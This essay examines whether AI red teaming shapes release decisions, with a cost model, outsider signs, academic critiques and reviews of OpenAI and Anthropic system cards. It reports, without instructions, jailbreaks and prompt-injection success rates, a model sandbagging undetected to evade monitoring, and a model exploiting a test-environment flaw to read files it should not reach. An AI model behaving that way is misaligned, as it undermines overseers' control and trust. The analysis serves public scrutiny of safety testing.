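A hypothetical example shows how much of a test's value depends on the response to it. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, which would do 100 units of damage after release. Delaying the release does 20 units of damage but gives engineers time to remove the flaw. A red team catches 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm.

Without the red-team test, releasing the model leads to an average loss of 10 and delaying it leads to a loss of 20, so the company should release it. With the test, there is an 8% chance that the team raises an alarm and a 2% chance that the model has a flaw the team misses.

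| Response to an alarm | Cost of delay | Damage from flaws the team caught | Damage from flaws it missed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always delay | 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 | 0 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 3.6 |
| Delay half the time | 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Never delay | 0 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 2 | 10 |

A company that acts on every alarm reduces its expected loss by 6.4, and one that acts on half of them reduces it by 3.2. A company that ignores them all still has an expected loss of 10, so the test did nothing to improve its decision. A better red team would not help, because even a perfect one would leave the loss at 10.

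In 92% of cases the red team raises no alarm and all three companies release the model, so they look the same from outside. An outsider who sees a clean test followed by a release learns almost nothing about what the company would have done after a bad result.

Ordinary incentives can be enough to lead a company to use red teaming to justify a release. In this example, an alarm means the flaw is certain, so delay makes sense for anyone who would bear more than 20 of the 100 units of damage. If the company would bear only 15 and the public the other 85, the company saves money by releasing a model it knows is flawed. It may still want the test because the test reassures customers.

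### Signs an outsider can look for

Outsiders rarely see how a company would have treated a bad result, so they have to rely on indirect signs:

- **The company fixed the release date before testing.** Companies plan launches in advance, so this is weak evidence unless the tests ended too late for anyone to act on them, or the date survived a bad result.
- **The scope omits the main risk.** Checking whether a model insults people reveals nothing about whether it can help with a cyberattack. Another team may have covered the missing risk, but then the company should be able to point to that work.
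- **The company never stated a result that would have stopped the release.** Without one, it can call almost any score acceptable. Some risks are hard to reduce to a score, but a company can still describe the evidence that would change its mind.
- **The company publishes effort without findings or fixes.** It may have good reason to keep a working attack secret. It can still report how many attacks succeeded and whether they worked after the repair.

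The most telling sign that red teaming is being used to justify a release is probably that the company never said what result would stop the release. Stating this in advance is easy and lets others check what happened. But a company can set a threshold so high that nobody expects the model to reach it. A threshold becomes much more credible once a model has crossed it and the company has done what it promised.

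In April 2025, Google didn't even tell outsiders how much testing it had done on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a Google DeepMind spokesperson said on 2 April that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published a report a week later, though it eventually did. The tests may have been excellent, but until the report came out, the public had to take Google's word for it.

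Disclosure also varied widely between companies. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, credited Anthropic with reporting more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude 4 Opus in detail. It rated the detail in Google DeepMind's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate and found no such evaluations reported for DeepSeek's R1.

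### The "security theater" debate

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI red teaming is security theatre, meaning protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They searched for reports and news stories about recent exercises and studied six, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also surveyed the research literature and analysed public comments sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

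A study of six AI red-teaming cases found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what decisions it should inform. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published in only three of the cases. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one type of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there, so harder risks may have gone untested.

Feffer and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than the phrase "security theater" suggests. They object to red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns, but accept that companies may use it effectively in private. They could judge only what companies had disclosed, and the models they studied are now several generations old. Their list of questions for future exercises is less dated. It includes the "threshold of acceptable risk", to be settled beforehand, and who is in charge of the fix afterwards. A company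 that answered both in public would be much harder to accuse of using red teaming merely to justify a release.

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft focus on the people who do the work in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). They write that red teaming offers "a kind of reassurance" to the public, governments and investors, and give the example of OpenAI, which featured its red teaming prominently when it announced its video model, Sora. They also ask who decides what counts as harm. Social media companies that relied on their own engineers to judge harmful posts often underestimated harms to women and minorities, and AI companies could repeat the mistake. If so, a test could omit a serious risk without anyone intending it.

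Their essay is not based on a particular empirical study, and it also contains an argument against the cynical view. Business customers want chatbots that behave reliably, so a company that finds and fixes its models' faults could win the market. This gives companies a strong incentive to fix flaws that customers notice, but a much weaker one to fix flaws that mainly hurt other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

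Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that companies start red teaming too late and look too narrowly. They think a red team should first ask whether AI is the right solution, a question that is skipped when testing starts with a finished model. They also want teams to examine the whole system around a model, including its users and the developer's own incentives. Without a process for tracking findings, making repairs and checking them, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise", though they do not expect organisations to address every risk. The paper draws on experience in computer security and does not measure how often AI companies fail to follow up on findings.

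The best reply to these critics is that a test can be useful even if it cannot stop a release. Suppose the company in the earlier example will release on schedule whatever the test finds, but can respond to an alarm with a quick fix that costs 5 and prevents 60% of the damage. Its expected cost falls from 10 to 5.6 (0.08 × 45 + 0.02 × 100), a saving of 4.4, though delaying the release would lower it further, to 3.6. Customers can also learn from published results which uses to avoid, and outsiders can use them as a dated record to check later claims.

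These are good reasons to run the test, but they don't justify citing it as evidence that the release was safe. The company could honestly say only that it had found certain flaws, reduced the damage they could do and released the model anyway.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September. It describes red teams that could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules behind its safeguards, which makes attacks easier to find. OpenAI says its searches "identified additional jailbreaks that elicited exploit-development assistance, for which we implemented mitigations", so the exercise changed the safeguards on the released model. The passage does not state how many jailbreaks were found or how well the fixes worked, only that testing of the fixes continues.

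Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The criteria are based on how much forbidden help an attack obtains and how much it degrades the model's abilities. The card does not report how many weaker attacks the companies found.

The card also reports that one part of the automated red teaming used about 200,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card had reported over 700,000. The lower figure covers only part of the work, and OpenAI says its attack methods have become more efficient, so OpenAI didn't necessarily test Astra less. But if less computing can mean better testing, readers can learn very little from the hours. The amount of work it took to find each successful attack would be more useful.

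OpenAI says that earlier automated red teaming found some universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden requests, and that it improved its coverage of them for GPT-5.6 as a result.

The card is much clearer about which results would stop a release in tests of dangerous abilities than in tests of safeguards. In one biology test, for example, the model predicts which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra scored 0.528, below OpenAI's threshold for concern of 0.600. OpenAI calls such thresholds preliminary, but readers can at least see how close the model came. The card gives no comparable figure for jailbreak testing. It says that an internal report informed the leadership's judgment that the safeguards were "sufficient", but not what would have made them insufficient.

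The other two signs are mostly absent. OpenAI considered cyberattacks the most serious risk, and the testing covered attacks both by malicious users and by the model on its own initiative. The schedule could also change, since OpenAI had slowed Astra's development in August because of its own evaluations.

The card also includes bad news that a company interested only in reassurance would probably have left out. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI released it with additional monitoring but conceded that the monitor could miss misbehaviour or intervene too late.

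Some of the card's information is useful to customers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in material it was reading. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who lets the model read untrusted web pages can use that figure to decide how much access to give it.

Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders dispute what it means. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the card's claims about alignment seem unjustified, and that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign. On 9 September, six days after customers began using the model, OpenAI sensibly added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

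### Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", so they would sometimes divert harmless requests to a weaker model. Anthropic wrote in the system card that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards appeared "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", a judgment based partly on internal and external red teaming.

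Penligent, a security company, reports that Anthropic said on 12 June that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model before launch. According to Anthropic, none of them had found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity.

Yet a jailbreak led the US to impose export controls on Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 had returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

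Anthropic's statement could still have been accurate, since a narrower jailbreak can exist even when testers have found no universal one. The government may also have overreacted. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a commentary from July, doubts that the concerns about the model's cyber abilities were well founded. Even so, thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak did little to predict whether the release would go smoothly. The number given with the repair was much more informative because it measured how a specific attack fared against the new filter. The filter was not a complete defence, though, since a patient attacker can keep trying.

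Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version for general use. The card's summary covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour, so it leaves out no obvious major risk. It says Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1.

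The summary also says of the cyber safeguards that "we have opted for a wider safety margin", which means the filters will block some harmless requests. Anthropic attributes the margin to the model's greater cyber abilities, not to an attack found by a red team. The card says that outside testers' input "contributes to our risk determinations" and to launch decisions, but does not say there what the input changed. The summary does disclose one specific finding, that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

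Anthropic is less precise than OpenAI about which biology results would stop a release. Its next biological threshold is the point at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong critique, says that the evaluations for this threshold have drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks", largely because models keep getting top marks on the formal tests. Judgment may well be better than a test that every new model passes easily, but it leaves more room for a convenient answer when a company is under pressure to release.

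The problem continued with the next release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold" in biology. He agreed that the model had not crossed that threshold, and he thinks Anthropic's process usually leads to good decisions. But he disagreed with the company's conclusion that the model had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. That conclusion came only days after METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about twice as fast.

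For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult biology problems with the model's help, and graders rated their reports. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. At least in biology, Anthropic could publish, before the next exercise, the score that would make it tighten the safeguards or delay the release.
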